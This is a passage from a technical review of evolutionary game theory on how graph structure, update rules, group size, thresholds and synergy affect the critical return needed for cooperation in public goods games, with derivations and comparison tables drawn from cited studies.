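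With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.67 and a defector's with probability 0.33. In random groups, both probabilities would be 0.5. If cooperators are very rare, a third of a cooperator's neighbours still cooperate, while a defector has almost no cooperating neighbours.

The difference between q_C and q_D is 1/(k − 1) at every x. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* explains this as a cooperator having, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector among k − 1 of its neighbours. That is one more out of three at k = 4 and one more out of seven at k = 8, so the advantage is proportionally smaller in a larger neighbourhood.

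Pairwise comparison leads to the same arrangement. Without payoffs, an individual copies a random neighbour half the time and otherwise does nothing, which only slows the process down. Payoffs have a small effect under weak selection, but *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* explains that the formula still applies because the make-up of neighbourhoods settles quickly, while the overall share of cooperators barely moves.

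The plus is more clustered than this typical arrangement. The centre has four cooperating neighbours and each arm has one, so 40 per cent of the cooperators' neighbours cooperate, compared with a third when cooperators are rare. Li, Broom and colleagues (2016) calculate that this proportion is 2/(k + 1) for any such cluster on a graph without triangles, in *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*.

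Assortment also extends, more weakly, to people two steps away. Someone two steps from a cooperator is more likely to cooperate than someone two steps from a defector, by 1/(k − 1)², or one ninth at k = 4. Combining this with the counts of shared groups gives the average payoffs. With k = 4, x = 0.5, r = 3 and c = 1, cooperators average 5.2 over their five games and defectors 4.8. In five random groups, cooperators would average 4 and defectors 6.

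For k = 4 the cooperators' lead is 1.8r − 5, which is positive for any r above 2.78. A positive lead isn't enough for cooperation to spread, because cooperators on a graph compete with nearby individuals, who also benefit from their contributions, rather than with everyone, as in a well-mixed population. The critical r is therefore higher than 2.78 under both pairwise comparison and death-birth updating.

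The formula for assortment assumes that an individual's neighbours are connected to one another only through that individual, which is exactly true only on an infinite tree. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes* still reports good agreement with simulations on small square lattices, which have many loops. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, found larger errors when they applied the same kind of approximation to the volunteer's dilemma. The approximation matched simulations on random regular graphs, where short loops are rare, but on lattices and on rings where each individual has four or more neighbours, volunteers needed a higher benefit than it predicted.

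### Other ways to form groups on a graph

Some models count only a player's payoff from the game it organises. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert write that a strict spatial game would add up five payoffs, but they use one to speed up their simulations and expect only minor changes. Peña, Wu and colleagues also give each player the payoff from a single game with its neighbours. A player's payoff then depends only on its own neighbours, and members of the same group no longer receive equal amounts because each collects from a different pool.

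Counting only a player's own game can make a large difference, as the plus shows. An arm then earns 0.4r − 1 and a diagonal defector 0.4r, so the arm earns less at any r. It earns more than the defector beyond its tip only if r is above 5. On a straight border, though, a cooperator earns 0.8r − 1 and the defector facing it 0.2r, so the cooperator earns more once r is above 1.67, compared with 2.27 when all five games count. Counting only one game therefore hurts small clusters of cooperators and helps large ones.

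Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, compared payoffs from all of a player's groups with payoffs from only the player's own group, on a square lattice with groups of up to 445 players. The difference was greatest when players could copy anyone from any group they belonged to. With payoffs from all groups, cooperators could survive at ever lower values of r/d as groups grew, whereas with payoffs from only a player's own group, an intermediate group size was best for cooperators.

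In another variant, from *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2009), each organiser invites only a fixed number of its neighbours, so group size can change while the network stays the same. If everyone on a regular graph invites d − 1 of their k neighbours at random, each player organises one game and joins d − 1 others on average, so the number of games per player still grows with group size. But neighbours' neighbours take up a smaller share of the places in a player's games when groups are smaller. On the square lattice, they take 22 per cent of the places in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of five.

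Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of group size using a cooperator with two cooperators and three defectors as neighbours. If it invites one neighbour, its group contains 1.4 cooperators on average, including itself. If it invites two, the average is 1.8. With c = 1, inviting two neighbours instead of one raises its payoff from this game from −0.16 to 0.08 if r/d is fixed at 0.6, but lowers it from 0.05 to −0.10 if r is fixed at 1.5. As in random groups, the effect of group size therefore depends on whether r or r/d is fixed.

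Some models average a player's payoffs instead of adding them, which on a regular graph only rescales the strength of selection. The same happens if a cooperator splits a single contribution of c evenly among its games instead of contributing c to each. The rescaling still matters when comparing graphs with different k. When payoffs are added, Perc and colleagues compensate for it by dividing the payoff difference by the group size in their copying rule.

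On irregular graphs, the choice between adding up and averaging payoffs can also change the critical r. Wang and Su consider two large stars, each a hub with many leaves, joined by a link between the hubs. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation for any r above 1 if players add up their payoffs, but only for r above 1.82 if they average them.

Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, object that neighbour groups introduce several unnoticed assumptions, including that groups overlap heavily and that an individual's links determine whom it can copy. Increasing the number of neighbours k from 4 to 8 raises both the group size and the number of games each individual plays from five to nine, doubles the number of individuals a player can copy, and cuts the difference between q_C and q_D from 1/3 to 1/7.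 Models that specify groups separately from links, for example on hypergraphs, can vary these quantities one at a time.

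## The return that cooperation needs on a regular graph

Whether a cooperator earns more than its neighbours depends on how the cooperators around it are arranged, so finding the critical multiplication factor r* requires averaging over all the arrangements that can arise while a strategy spreads. Under weak selection we can calculate this average exactly, because payoffs barely affect the arrangements that random copying produces.

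For the linear game on a large graph without triangles, r* is d²/(d + 2) under death-birth updating and d under pairwise comparison. The derivation below follows Wang and Szolnoki.

### Whom a cooperator competes with

A random walk starts at a cooperator and moves to a random neighbour at each step. Let U_n be the average payoff, added up over all d games, of the individual reached after n steps. U_0 is the cooperator's own payoff, and U_1 is the average payoff of its neighbours. A two-step walk sometimes returns to the cooperator, so U_2 averages over the cooperator and the individuals two steps away.

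Under death-birth updating, a cooperator gains a copy when a neighbour dies and the cooperator wins the empty place. If selection is weak, its chance of winning is

(1/k) · [1 + w(its own payoff − the average payoff of the k candidates)].

The neighbours of the empty place compete to fill it, so a two-step walk from the cooperator through that place ends at one of the competitors. The cooperator dies as often as anyone else. Adding up its chances of filling each of its k neighbours' places shows that cooperators increase on average if U_0 > U_2. Under pairwise comparison, every contest is between two neighbours, so cooperators increase if U_0 > U_1.

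To calculate these payoffs, let q_n be the chance that the individual reached after n steps cooperates. Then q_0 = 1, and q_1 is the probability q_C that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates. The payoff is

U_n = (rc/d)(q_n + 2k·q_(n+1) + k²·q_(n+2)) − dc·q_n.

The game that this individual organises contains the individual (q_n) and its k neighbours (q_(n+1)). Each of the k games that its neighbours organise contains the organiser (q_(n+1)) and the organiser's k neighbours (q_(n+2)). The last term is the cost of contributing to d games. Comparing U_0 with U_2 requires q_0 to q_4, because U_n depends on q_n, q_(n+1) and q_(n+2).

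### Tracing strategies back

Suppose payoffs have no effect. Each individual copied their strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. If we trace two individuals' strategies back in time, the two lines of descent move over the graph like random walks until they meet at a common source. The two individuals can have different strategies only if a mutation has occurred since then. If mutations are rare, the chance that their strategies differ is proportional to T_n, the average time since the lines met for two individuals n steps apart. Wang and Szolnoki add mutation only to calculate this chance, and their result does not depend on the mutation rate.

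Measure time in copying events, each of which moves one of the two lines by one random step. Going back by one event turns two lines that were n steps apart into two lines that are n + 1 steps apart, so T_n is usually 1 + T_(n+1). The exception is a walk that has ended where it began, which happens with probability p_n. The two lines are then already one, and the time is 0 instead of 1 + T_1. So

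T_n = 1 + T_(n+1) − p_n(1 + T_1).

Averaged over very long walks, p_n is 1/N and T_n stops changing, which gives 1 + T_1 = N. The equation becomes

T_(n+1) = T_n + N·p_n − 1.

A walk of no steps is always at its start, so p_0 = 1. Nobody is their own neighbour, so p_1 = 0. A two-step walk returns if the second step reverses the first, so p_2 = 1/k. A three-step walk can return only around a triangle, and we write p for its chance of doing so. In a very large population this gives:

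| Steps from the cooperator (n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_n/N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/k | 1 + 1/k + p |

T_1 and T_2 are equal. Most two-step walks end further from the cooperator than one-step walks do, but one in k returns to the cooperator, which exactly offsets the extra distance.

### Death-birth updating

Each q_n falls in proportion to T_n, so the condition U_0 > U_2 becomes

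(r/d)[(T_2 − T_0) + 2k(T_3 − T_1) + k²(T_4 − T_2)] > d(T_2 − T_0).

Without triangles, the three terms in the square brackets are 1, 2 and k (in units of N), which add up to d + 2. The right-hand side is d. Selection therefore favours cooperation if r exceeds

r* = d²/(d + 2).

Li, Wu and Wang had found the same formula by pair approximation, the method behind the assortment formula in the last section. On a ring, where d = 3, it gives 9/5, which matches an exact calculation by van Veelen and colleagues. Li, Wu and Wang also ran a million simulations for each setting on random regular graphs of 400 individuals. The formula predicted well the return at which a lone cooperator's chance of taking over passed 1/400.

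| Group size d | Neighbours k | r* | r*/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 8 | 7.36 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 24 | 23.15 | 0.93 |

As with random groups, cooperation on the graph needs a higher r in larger groups. In large populations, the graph lowers the critical r by 2d/(d + 2) compared with random groups. This reduction is 1.2 in groups of three and 1.85 in groups of 25. It always stays below 2, so it shrinks relative to the critical r as groups grow.

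On a regular graph, group size affects whether selection favours cooperation even when r/d is fixed, unlike in random groups from a large population. At r/d = 0.8, selection favours cooperation in neighbour groups of up to seven and defection in groups of nine or more, while in random groups it favours defection at every size. If r is fixed at 3, selection favours cooperation only in neighbour groups of three and four.

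We can also read the formula in terms of who receives a contribution. A cooperator's contributions to its d games create d² shares of rc/d. The cooperator gets d of these shares back, and each neighbour gets two, because neighbours share two games. The condition is that the cooperator's d shares plus one neighbour's two are worth more than the total cost dc. Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, reached this rule for microbes whose product drifts from cell to cell. Selection favours producers if the benefit a producer keeps plus the average benefit one neighbour receives exceeds the cost of production.

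By another measure, the condition is quite strict. Li, Broom and colleagues subtract the cooperator's own share from both its cost and the benefit it creates. What it gives to others must then be more than d(d − 1)/2 times its net loss, which is 10 times in groups of five. In a donation game, where each individual plays separately with each of four neighbours, the threshold is only four times the cost. It is higher in the public goods game because much of the benefit goes to individuals two steps away, who compete with the cooperator under death-birth updating.

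### Pairwise comparison

If competitors are direct neighbours, the condition U_0 > U_1 becomes

(r/d)[(T_1 − T_0) + 2k(T_2 − T_1) + k²(T_3 − T_2)] > d(T_1 − T_0).

The three terms in brackets are now 1, 0 and k, which add up to d, so cooperation needs r > d. This is the same condition as for random groups in a large population, even though cooperators are as clustered as under death-birth updating.

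The next table shows why clustering helps under only one rule. It gives average payoffs from five games on a large graph with k = 4, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, calculated with the assortment formula.

| r | Cooperator (U_0) | Its average neighbour (U_1) | Two steps away (U_2) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.20 | 5.87 | 5.47 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 8.60 | 8.93 | 8.40 | 7.50 |
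| 5 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 11.33 | 10.00 |

At every r in the table, cooperators earn more than the population average. Their neighbours do too, because they are near the same cooperators and some of them contribute nothing. When r is 4, a cooperator earns 0.33 less than its average neighbour but 0.20 more than the average individual at the end of a two-step walk. At this r, cooperation therefore declines under pairwise comparison and spreads under death-birth updating.

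The brackets in the two conditions show this in general. Under pairwise comparison they add up to d shares, which is what a cooperator gets back from its own contributions. Whatever else it gains by living among cooperators, its neighbours gain equally, so the comparison depends only on whether it gets back more than it contributes. Under death-birth updating it competes with individuals two steps away, which miss some of the neighbourhood's benefits, and the two extra shares measure this difference.

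Because a cooperator in the public goods game keeps part of what it produces, a high enough r always favours cooperation under pairwise comparison, unless everyone is linked to everyone else. In the donation game, where a cooperator keeps nothing, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation under that rule. Under birth-death updating, an individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that this rule also never favours cooperation in the donation game on a regular graph, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

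Under pairwise comparison, the critical r is the same on a graph as in random groups, but the speed of evolution differs. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, the replicator equation for the linear game on a large graph differs from that for random groups only by a factor, which is (k − 2)/(k − 1) if individuals play the same number of games in both. With four neighbours, change is two thirds as fast, because fewer links join a cooperator to a defector and copying someone with the same strategy changes nothing.

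### Rules in between

Under a third common rule, imitation, a random individual either keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's, choosing among all d strategies in proportion to fitness. It therefore competes with its neighbours, and they compete with one another. Cooperators increase if U_0 is greater than (2U_1 + kU_2)/(k + 2), and r* lies between the values for the other two rules, at 3.95 in groups of five.

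Wang and Szolnoki also give each individual some inertia, an extra weight on its own current strategy. As inertia grows, r* in groups of five rises from 3.95 towards 5. If the weight on an individual's own strategy shrinks to zero, imitation becomes death-birth updating and r* falls to 3.57. They argue that inertia harms cooperation because clusters grow more slowly, which leaves more borders where defectors can exploit cooperators. But inertia also slows the growth of clusters under pairwise comparison, where they find that it leaves r* unchanged. A better explanation is that inertia gives an individual's own payoff more weight when it chooses a strategy, so more of the competition is between neighbours.

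Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) vary two features of copying separately in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*: how many neighbours an individual observes, and how much weight it gives to its own payoff. In the donation game, cooperation does best when individuals ignore their own payoff. Whether they then compare two neighbours or all of them makes no difference, because any two neighbours of the same individual are two steps apart. The same holds in public goods games if the graph has enough triangles. If it has too few, Wang, Zhou and colleagues find that cooperation does better when individuals rely more on their own payoff and observe fewer neighbours. Population size explains why death-birth updating nevertheless had the lower r* in the comparison above, as a later example shows.

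### Triangles

With triangles, the bracket for death-birth updating gains a term k²p, and

r* = d²/[d + 2 + (d − 1)²p].

The new term is the average number of neighbours that two linked individuals have in common. Each common neighbour adds a shared group, so the denominator is d plus the average number of groups that an individual shares with a neighbour. On a square lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, including the four diagonal ones, p is 3/64 and neighbours share five groups on average. This gives r* = 81/14, or about 5.79, compared with 7.36 from the triangle-free formula.

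| Graph | d | Groups shared with a neighbour, on average | r* | r* from the triangle-free formula | r*/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 5 | 2 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Kagome lattice | 5 | 3 | 3.13 | 3.57 | 0.63 |
| Triangular lattice | 7 | 4 | 4.45 | 5.44 | 0.64 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 9 | 5 | 5.79 | 7.36 | 0.64 |
| Square lattice, 24 neighbours | 25 | 14 | 16.03 | 23.15 | 0.64 |

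The last two rows change the conclusion about group size. On graphs without triangles, r*/d rises towards 1 as groups grow, and the advantage over random groups fades. On a lattice, widening a square neighbourhood makes the neighbourhoods of linked individuals overlap more, and r*/d stays at about 0.64 whatever the width. At r/d = 0.7, selection favours defection on the ordinary square lattice but cooperation in the much larger groups on the lattices with 8 and 24 neighbours. Larger groups still need a higher r, but only in proportion to their size.

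Triangles have no effect under pairwise comparison. The condition for pairwise comparison involves only T_0 to T_3, which depend on walks of up to two steps, and going around a triangle takes three. The condition for death-birth updating also involves T_4, because it takes two steps to reach a competitor and two more to reach the members of the competitor's games. Wang and Su found the same contrast on irregular networks. They started from a ring of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, which has many triangles, and redirected links at random. As the triangles disappeared, r* rose noticeably under death-birth updating but not under pairwise comparison.

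### Small populations

In a population of N individuals, each T_n is slightly smaller than in the table above, by n. Keeping these corrections gives, under pairwise comparison,

r* = d(N − 1)/(N − d).

This is exactly the value for random groups in a well-mixed population of the same size. It holds for every lattice with joined edges, whatever its shape. Under death-birth updating,

r* = d²(N − 2)/[N(d + 2 + (d − 1)²p) − 2d²].

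| N | d = 5, death-birth | d = 5, pairwise comparison | d = 9, death-birth | d = 9, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 9.91 | 13.50 |
| 100 | 3.77 | 5.21 | 6.41 | 9.79 |
| 400 | 3.62 | 5.05 | 5.93 | 9.18 |
| Very large | 3.57 | 5.00 | 5.79 | 9.00 |

The groups of five are on the ordinary square lattice, and the groups of nine are on the lattice with diagonal neighbours. As with random groups, a small population has more effect when groups are large. With 25 individuals, cooperation in groups of nine requires r above nine even under death-birth updating, so selection can oppose cooperation even when each contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in.

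In a small population with many links, death-birth updating can be worse for cooperation than pairwise comparison. For example, suppose 20 individuals are split into two camps of ten, and each is linked to everyone in the other camp and nobody in their own. Each group then has 11 members, and the graph has no triangles. On this graph, r* is 23.2 under pairwise comparison and 121 under death-birth updating.

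We can check the second number directly. When someone dies, the ten members of the other camp compete for the place. They all play in the ten games organised by the dead individual's camp, so contributions to those games bring them all the same return. A cooperator's contribution raises its return above its rivals' only in the game it organises itself, where it gets back rc/11 and they get nothing. Its contributions to all 11 games cost 11c, so it earns more than a defecting rival only if r exceeds 11 × 11.

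On a graph without triangles, cooperation needs the higher r under death-birth updating whenever the population size N is below (k² + k + 2)/2, which is 56 for ten neighbours and 11 for four. This explains the result of Wang, Zhou and colleagues on relying on one's own payoff, which holds only when the population is small compared with the square of the number of neighbours.

### What the formulas assume

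We used the weak-selection assumption when we traced strategies back as if payoffs had no effect. Under this assumption payoffs have only a small effect, and r* is the value of r above which that effect favours cooperation, but r* doesn't give the effect's size. On a square lattice of 400 individuals with r = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a lone cooperator has about a 0.6 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 0.25 per cent without selection.

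The analysis also assumes that one strategy eventually takes over. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) illustrates when this stops being a good description, using a two-player game on a lattice of 10,000 individuals. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population soon settled on one strategy. At 0.1, both strategies persisted in a shifting pattern. The quantity of interest is then the share of cooperators, which r* doesn't predict.

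Wang and Szolnoki tested their formula with simulations on square lattices of 25, 400 and 10,000 individuals, half of them cooperators at the start. On average, cooperators made up more than half the population at the end when r was above the calculated r*, and less than half when it was below. The evidence is strongest for the two smaller lattices, where they averaged over two million runs for 25 individuals and 10,000 runs for 400. For the largest lattice, they used a single run of limited length at each value of r.

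Pair approximation makes assumptions that the random-walk derivation doesn't need. Wang, Li and Szolnoki list an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles. The approximation describes a population only by its pairs of neighbours, so it doesn't track whether two neighbours of one individual are also linked to each other. Its formula for r* therefore has no term for triangles.

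For the linear game, "no short loops" can be relaxed to "no triangles", because longer loops don't change r*. Pair approximation ignores the many loops of four in a square lattice, yet its r* of 25/7 is exactly right for a very large one. These loops change p_4, the chance of returning after four steps, but p_4 would first affect T_5, and neither condition goes beyond T_4. The assortment formula is less robust. On a large square lattice without selection, clusters keep growing extremely slowly, so the difference between q_C and q_D never quite settles at 1/(k − 1). This growth shrinks all the differences between q_0 and q_4 by the same factor, which cancels from r*.

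The derivation requires that the graph look the same from every individual's position, as lattices with joined edges do. It also requires linear payoffs, because comparing two players' payoffs then involves only the chance that two individuals share a strategy. In other games the comparison can depend on the strategies of three or more individuals at once, and then T_n alone is not enough.

### Irregular networks

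When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, no single T_n applies to everyone. Wang and Su instead solve one linear equation per pair of individuals to find each pair's average meeting time, then calculate r* from these times. This is exact under weak selection for any network, but it takes a lot of memory. Wang, Li and Szolnoki know of no published calculation for more than about 5,000 individuals, while an ordinary laptop can simulate 160,000.

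Wang and Su applied the method to all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight individuals. Under each update rule, r* was 30 or less on about 99 per cent of them. Some r was enough on every network except the one where everyone is linked to everyone else. Networks with few links had the lowest r*. In the donation game, by contrast, no network supported cooperation under pairwise comparison, and more than half did not under death-birth updating.

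Wang and Su conclude that real networks support cooperation less well than regular graphs do. For 16 allied and rival tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, with an average of 7.25 links each, r* was 1.8 to 2.3 times that average, or roughly 13 to 17, depending on the update rule and on whether players add up or average their payoffs. Much of this high r* comes from the small population, though, since even a regular graph of 16 individuals with seven neighbours each needs r above 15 under pairwise comparison.

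The star is the clearest example that a large group need not raise r*. One hub is linked to n leaves, which have no other links. The hub organises a group of n + 1, and each leaf organises a pair with the hub. Under death-birth updating, r* is exactly 4 with three leaves or a thousand. Under pairwise comparison, r* is 4.64 with nine leaves and 4.05 with a hundred, and it approaches 4 as the star grows.

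Wang and Su explain the value of 4 under death-birth updating as the two games a leaf plays times the two players in its pair. A leaf that dies always takes the hub's strategy, so payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's group. Compared with a defecting leaf, a cooperating leaf gets an extra rc/2 from its own pair but pays c in each of two games, so it does better if r/2 exceeds 2.

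A leaf needs about the same r to gain from contributing. At r = 4, it gets back 2c from its contribution to its own pair, which covers both of its contributions, and a little more from the hub's group. A star has a low r* because half of each leaf's games are pairs, and selection favours cooperation on a star only once contributing brings a net gain. On a regular graph under death-birth updating, r* is below d, so cooperation can spread even though each contributor loses by contributing.

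Linking several stars through their hubs makes this possible for stars too. If m hubs are all linked to one another, each hub has many leaves, and players average their payoffs, r* is 4m/(2m − 1) under pairwise comparison and (12m − 4)/(9m − 7) under death-birth updating. As m grows, these values approach 2 and 4/3, below the 4 that a leaf needs to recover its contributions. This is probably because hubs can copy one another, and a hub surrounded by cooperating leaves earns more than one surrounded by defectors.

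## Thresholds and synergy among neighbours

In a large population playing the linear game, cooperation requires a lower r in groups of neighbours than in random groups under death-birth updating, and the same r under pairwise comparison. When the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute, playing with neighbours can make cooperation either easier or harder.

### When every member must contribute

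Li, Broom and colleagues study the stag hunt with the highest possible threshold, M = d. If all d members contribute, each receives rc. If even one defects, the pool pays nothing and the others lose their contributions. With random groups in a large population, cooperators spread, as in any game that needs every member, if their share x is above a barrier. Here the condition is

r · x^(d−1) > 1.

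The barrier is therefore x = (1/r)^(1/(d−1)), which a large enough share of cooperators exceeds for any r above 1.

On a large graph without triangles, Li, Broom and colleagues add up payoffs from all of a player's neighbour groups and use death-birth updating. Their equation for the spread of cooperators then reduces to the condition

r · q_C^(d−1) > (d − 1)/(d − 2),

where q_C is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates. Clustering makes q_C larger than x, which helps cooperators, but the right-hand side is now above 1, which hurts them. If nearly everyone cooperates, q_C is close to 1, and cooperators can win only if r > (d − 1)/(d − 2). If cooperators are very rare, q_C is 1/(d − 2), and they can spread only if r > (d − 1)(d − 2)^(d−2).

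In groups of six, these limits are 1.25 and 1,280. The table shows the share of cooperators needed at the start.

| r | Random groups | Neighbour groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98% | defectors always win |
| 1.5 | 92% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | 55% |
| 100 | 40% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 22% | cooperators always win |

The graph lowers the barrier for cooperators when r is above 2.31 and raises it when r is below that. When r is below 1.25, cooperators have no chance on the graph.

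A defector always earns zero in this game because any group with a defector fails. With random groups and few defectors, almost every cooperator is in successful groups and earns r − 1 per game (with c = 1), which is more than zero for any r above 1. On a graph, cooperators do badly at low r because the ones that compete with a defector are close to it, and the defector makes some of their groups fail.

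Under death-birth updating, a cooperator and a defector compete when both are neighbours of an individual that has died. The dead individual's group included the defector, so it failed and the cooperator lost its contribution there. If the dead individual was also a defector, the cooperator's own group failed too. In groups of six, a cooperator with no other defectors nearby therefore earns 5r − 6 if the dead individual was a cooperator and 4r − 6 if it was a defector. When defectors are rare, about four in five of these contests follow the death of a cooperator, so the cooperator earns 4.8r − 6 on average, which is positive only if r is above 1.25.

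Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes directly with a defecting neighbour, so at least two of its groups always fail. By the same reasoning, the minimum r is then d/(d − 2), or 1.5 in groups of six.

Li, Broom and colleagues correctly conclude that population structure doesn't always help cooperation. But the graph rules out cooperation only in a narrow range of r, and random groups do little better there. At r = 1.25, random groups need 96 per cent cooperators at the start.

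Group size pushes the two limits in opposite directions:

| Group size d | Cooperators can win if r is above | The graph lowers the barrier if r is above | Cooperators always win if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 12 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2.24 | 108 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 2.31 | 1,280 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 2.44 | 6.6 million |

Once nearly everyone cooperates, cooperation can persist at a lower r in larger groups, because one defector spoils a smaller fraction of a nearby cooperator's games. But a few cooperators among defectors have almost no chance of filling a large group. In the linear game, by contrast, a lone cooperator is favoured on the same kind of graph at an r of only 7.36 when groups have nine members.

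### Synergy and discounting

Li, Wu and Wang study the game in which each further contribution is worth δ times the one before, using neighbour groups and death-birth updating. They ask when a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. The table gives the critical r from their equations for a large population, and the last column gives the critical r for random groups under the same test.

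| Group size d | Graph, δ = 0.95 | Graph, δ = 1 | Graph, δ = 1.05 | Random groups, δ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 21 | 26 | 19 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| 41 | 70 | 39 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| 61 | 132 | 59 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| 101 | 315 | 99 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

With discounting, more neighbours always make cooperation harder, and the critical r rises much faster than in the linear game. With weak synergy, cooperation is hardest at a moderate number of neighbours. At δ = 1.05, the critical r peaks at around 45 neighbours and then falls, because growing synergy outweighs the shrinking shares.

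The last column shows the same rise and fall for random groups, which suggests that the pattern comes mainly from sharing a synergistic good among more people, not from the graph. This conflicts with Li, Wu and Wang's conclusion that synergy works with strangers but not with neighbours. At the same group size, the graph lowers the critical r when groups are small and makes almost no difference when they are large.

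Stronger synergy moves the worst case to smaller neighbourhoods. At δ = 1.5, five or six neighbours are worst. Li, Wu and Wang find that when synergy is strong enough, the hump disappears and every extra neighbour helps. By their equations, this happens at a δ of around 3, which is far higher than real goods are likely to have.

Synergy also makes cooperation easier to maintain than to start. With 40 neighbours and δ = 1.05, selection opposes the spread of a lone defector when r is above 9.7, but favours the spread of a lone cooperator only when r is above 18.2. This is because a lone cooperator makes only the first, least valuable contributions, while a lone defector is in groups where contributions are already worth a great deal. Discounting makes cooperation easier to start than to maintain. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, both critical values of r are 18/(3δ² + 4δ + 3).

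Li, Wu and Wang also ran the simulations that checked their linear formula at δ = 0.9 and 1.1. The critical values again matched well, even on random graphs where only the average number of neighbours was fixed. The largest discrepancy was on random graphs with ten neighbours on average and δ = 1.1. According to the equations, the critical r at δ = 1.1 peaks at more than 20 neighbours, so the simulations support its rise better than its later fall.

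The derivation also calculates a player's payoff from the average number of cooperators in the group, when it should average the payoffs over all the possible numbers. The two are equal only if payoffs are linear. At δ = 1.05 and 40 neighbours, they differ by only about 1 per cent, but the difference grows with synergy, and the approximation would fail completely for a threshold.

Structure also helps cooperation when groups are defined separately from links. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* gives the critical r for players who each belong to a fixed number of groups of three. With three groups per player, the critical r is 1.55 at δ = 1.5, compared with 2.18 for random groups, and 3.44 at δ = 0.5, compared with 4.24.

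### Structure coefficients

Each of these results needed its own calculation. Under weak selection, there is a way to separate the effect of the population from the effect of the game. Let a_j be a cooperator's payoff and b_j a defector's payoff when j of their d − 1 co-players cooperate. A lone cooperator is then more likely to take over than a lone defector if

σ_0 f_0 + σ_1 f_1 + … + σ_(d−1) f_(d−1) > 0, where f_j = a_j − b_(d−1−j).

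Each f_j is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's when both have j co-players of their own kind. Peña, Wu and colleagues call it the gain from flipping, because it equals the change in a defector's payoff if everyone in its group switches strategy at once. The weights σ_j, called structure coefficients, depend on the population structure and the update rule but not on the payoffs.

Multiplying all d coefficients by the same number changes nothing, so only d − 1 of them are independent, and a two-player game has just one. If we scale the coefficients to add up to 1, we can read σ_j as the effective probability that a player has j co-players of its own kind.

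Peña, Wu and colleagues give these values for groups of four on a large graph where everyone has three neighbours. They use death-birth updating and count only the game that a player organises.

| Co-players of the same kind (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neighbour groups | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

In the linear game, only the average of j matters. It is 1.5 in random groups and 2 on the graph, which lowers the critical r from 4 to 2. (It would be 2.67 if players added up payoffs from all their games.) In a game with a threshold, the individual coefficients matter. Suppose each member gets a benefit v if at least M of the four contribute. The coefficients then give the value that v/c must exceed:

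| Cooperators needed (M) | Random groups | Neighbour groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.20 |

The threshold makes no difference to this test with random groups, but it makes a large difference on the graph. Neighbours help cooperation most when two or three of the four group members must contribute, and least when one volunteer is enough or everyone must contribute. These last two games have the same critical value because in both, a cooperator can do better than a defector only if the cooperator is surrounded by cooperators and the defector by defectors, which happens with probability 0.31 on the graph.

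Su, Zhou and Wang (2018), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, extend the method to players who do different jobs. In one example, a group needs at least one cooperator of each of two kinds, like army ants that must do different tasks to carry prey. They compare this with a group that needs any two cooperators. When each player has 40 neighbours, dividing the labour greatly lowers the benefit needed for cooperation if only one neighbour is of the player's own kind, but raises it if 39 are.

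The reason is how easily a player can free-ride. A defector with only one neighbour of its own kind gets the benefit only if that neighbour does their shared task, so the two are effectively in a group of two, whatever the size of the full group. If 39 neighbours share its task, a defector can rely on them to do it, while a cooperator's effort is wasted unless the single neighbour of the other kind also contributes. Simulations agreed well with these predictions.

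### Ranking population structures

When a single coefficient describes each population structure, any two structures can be ranked, and the one with the larger coefficient favours cooperation in more games. Peña, Wu and Traulsen (2016), in *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games*, examine how far structures can still be ranked this way when there are several coefficients. They consider all games in which players benefit when more of their co-players cooperate and payoffs are higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

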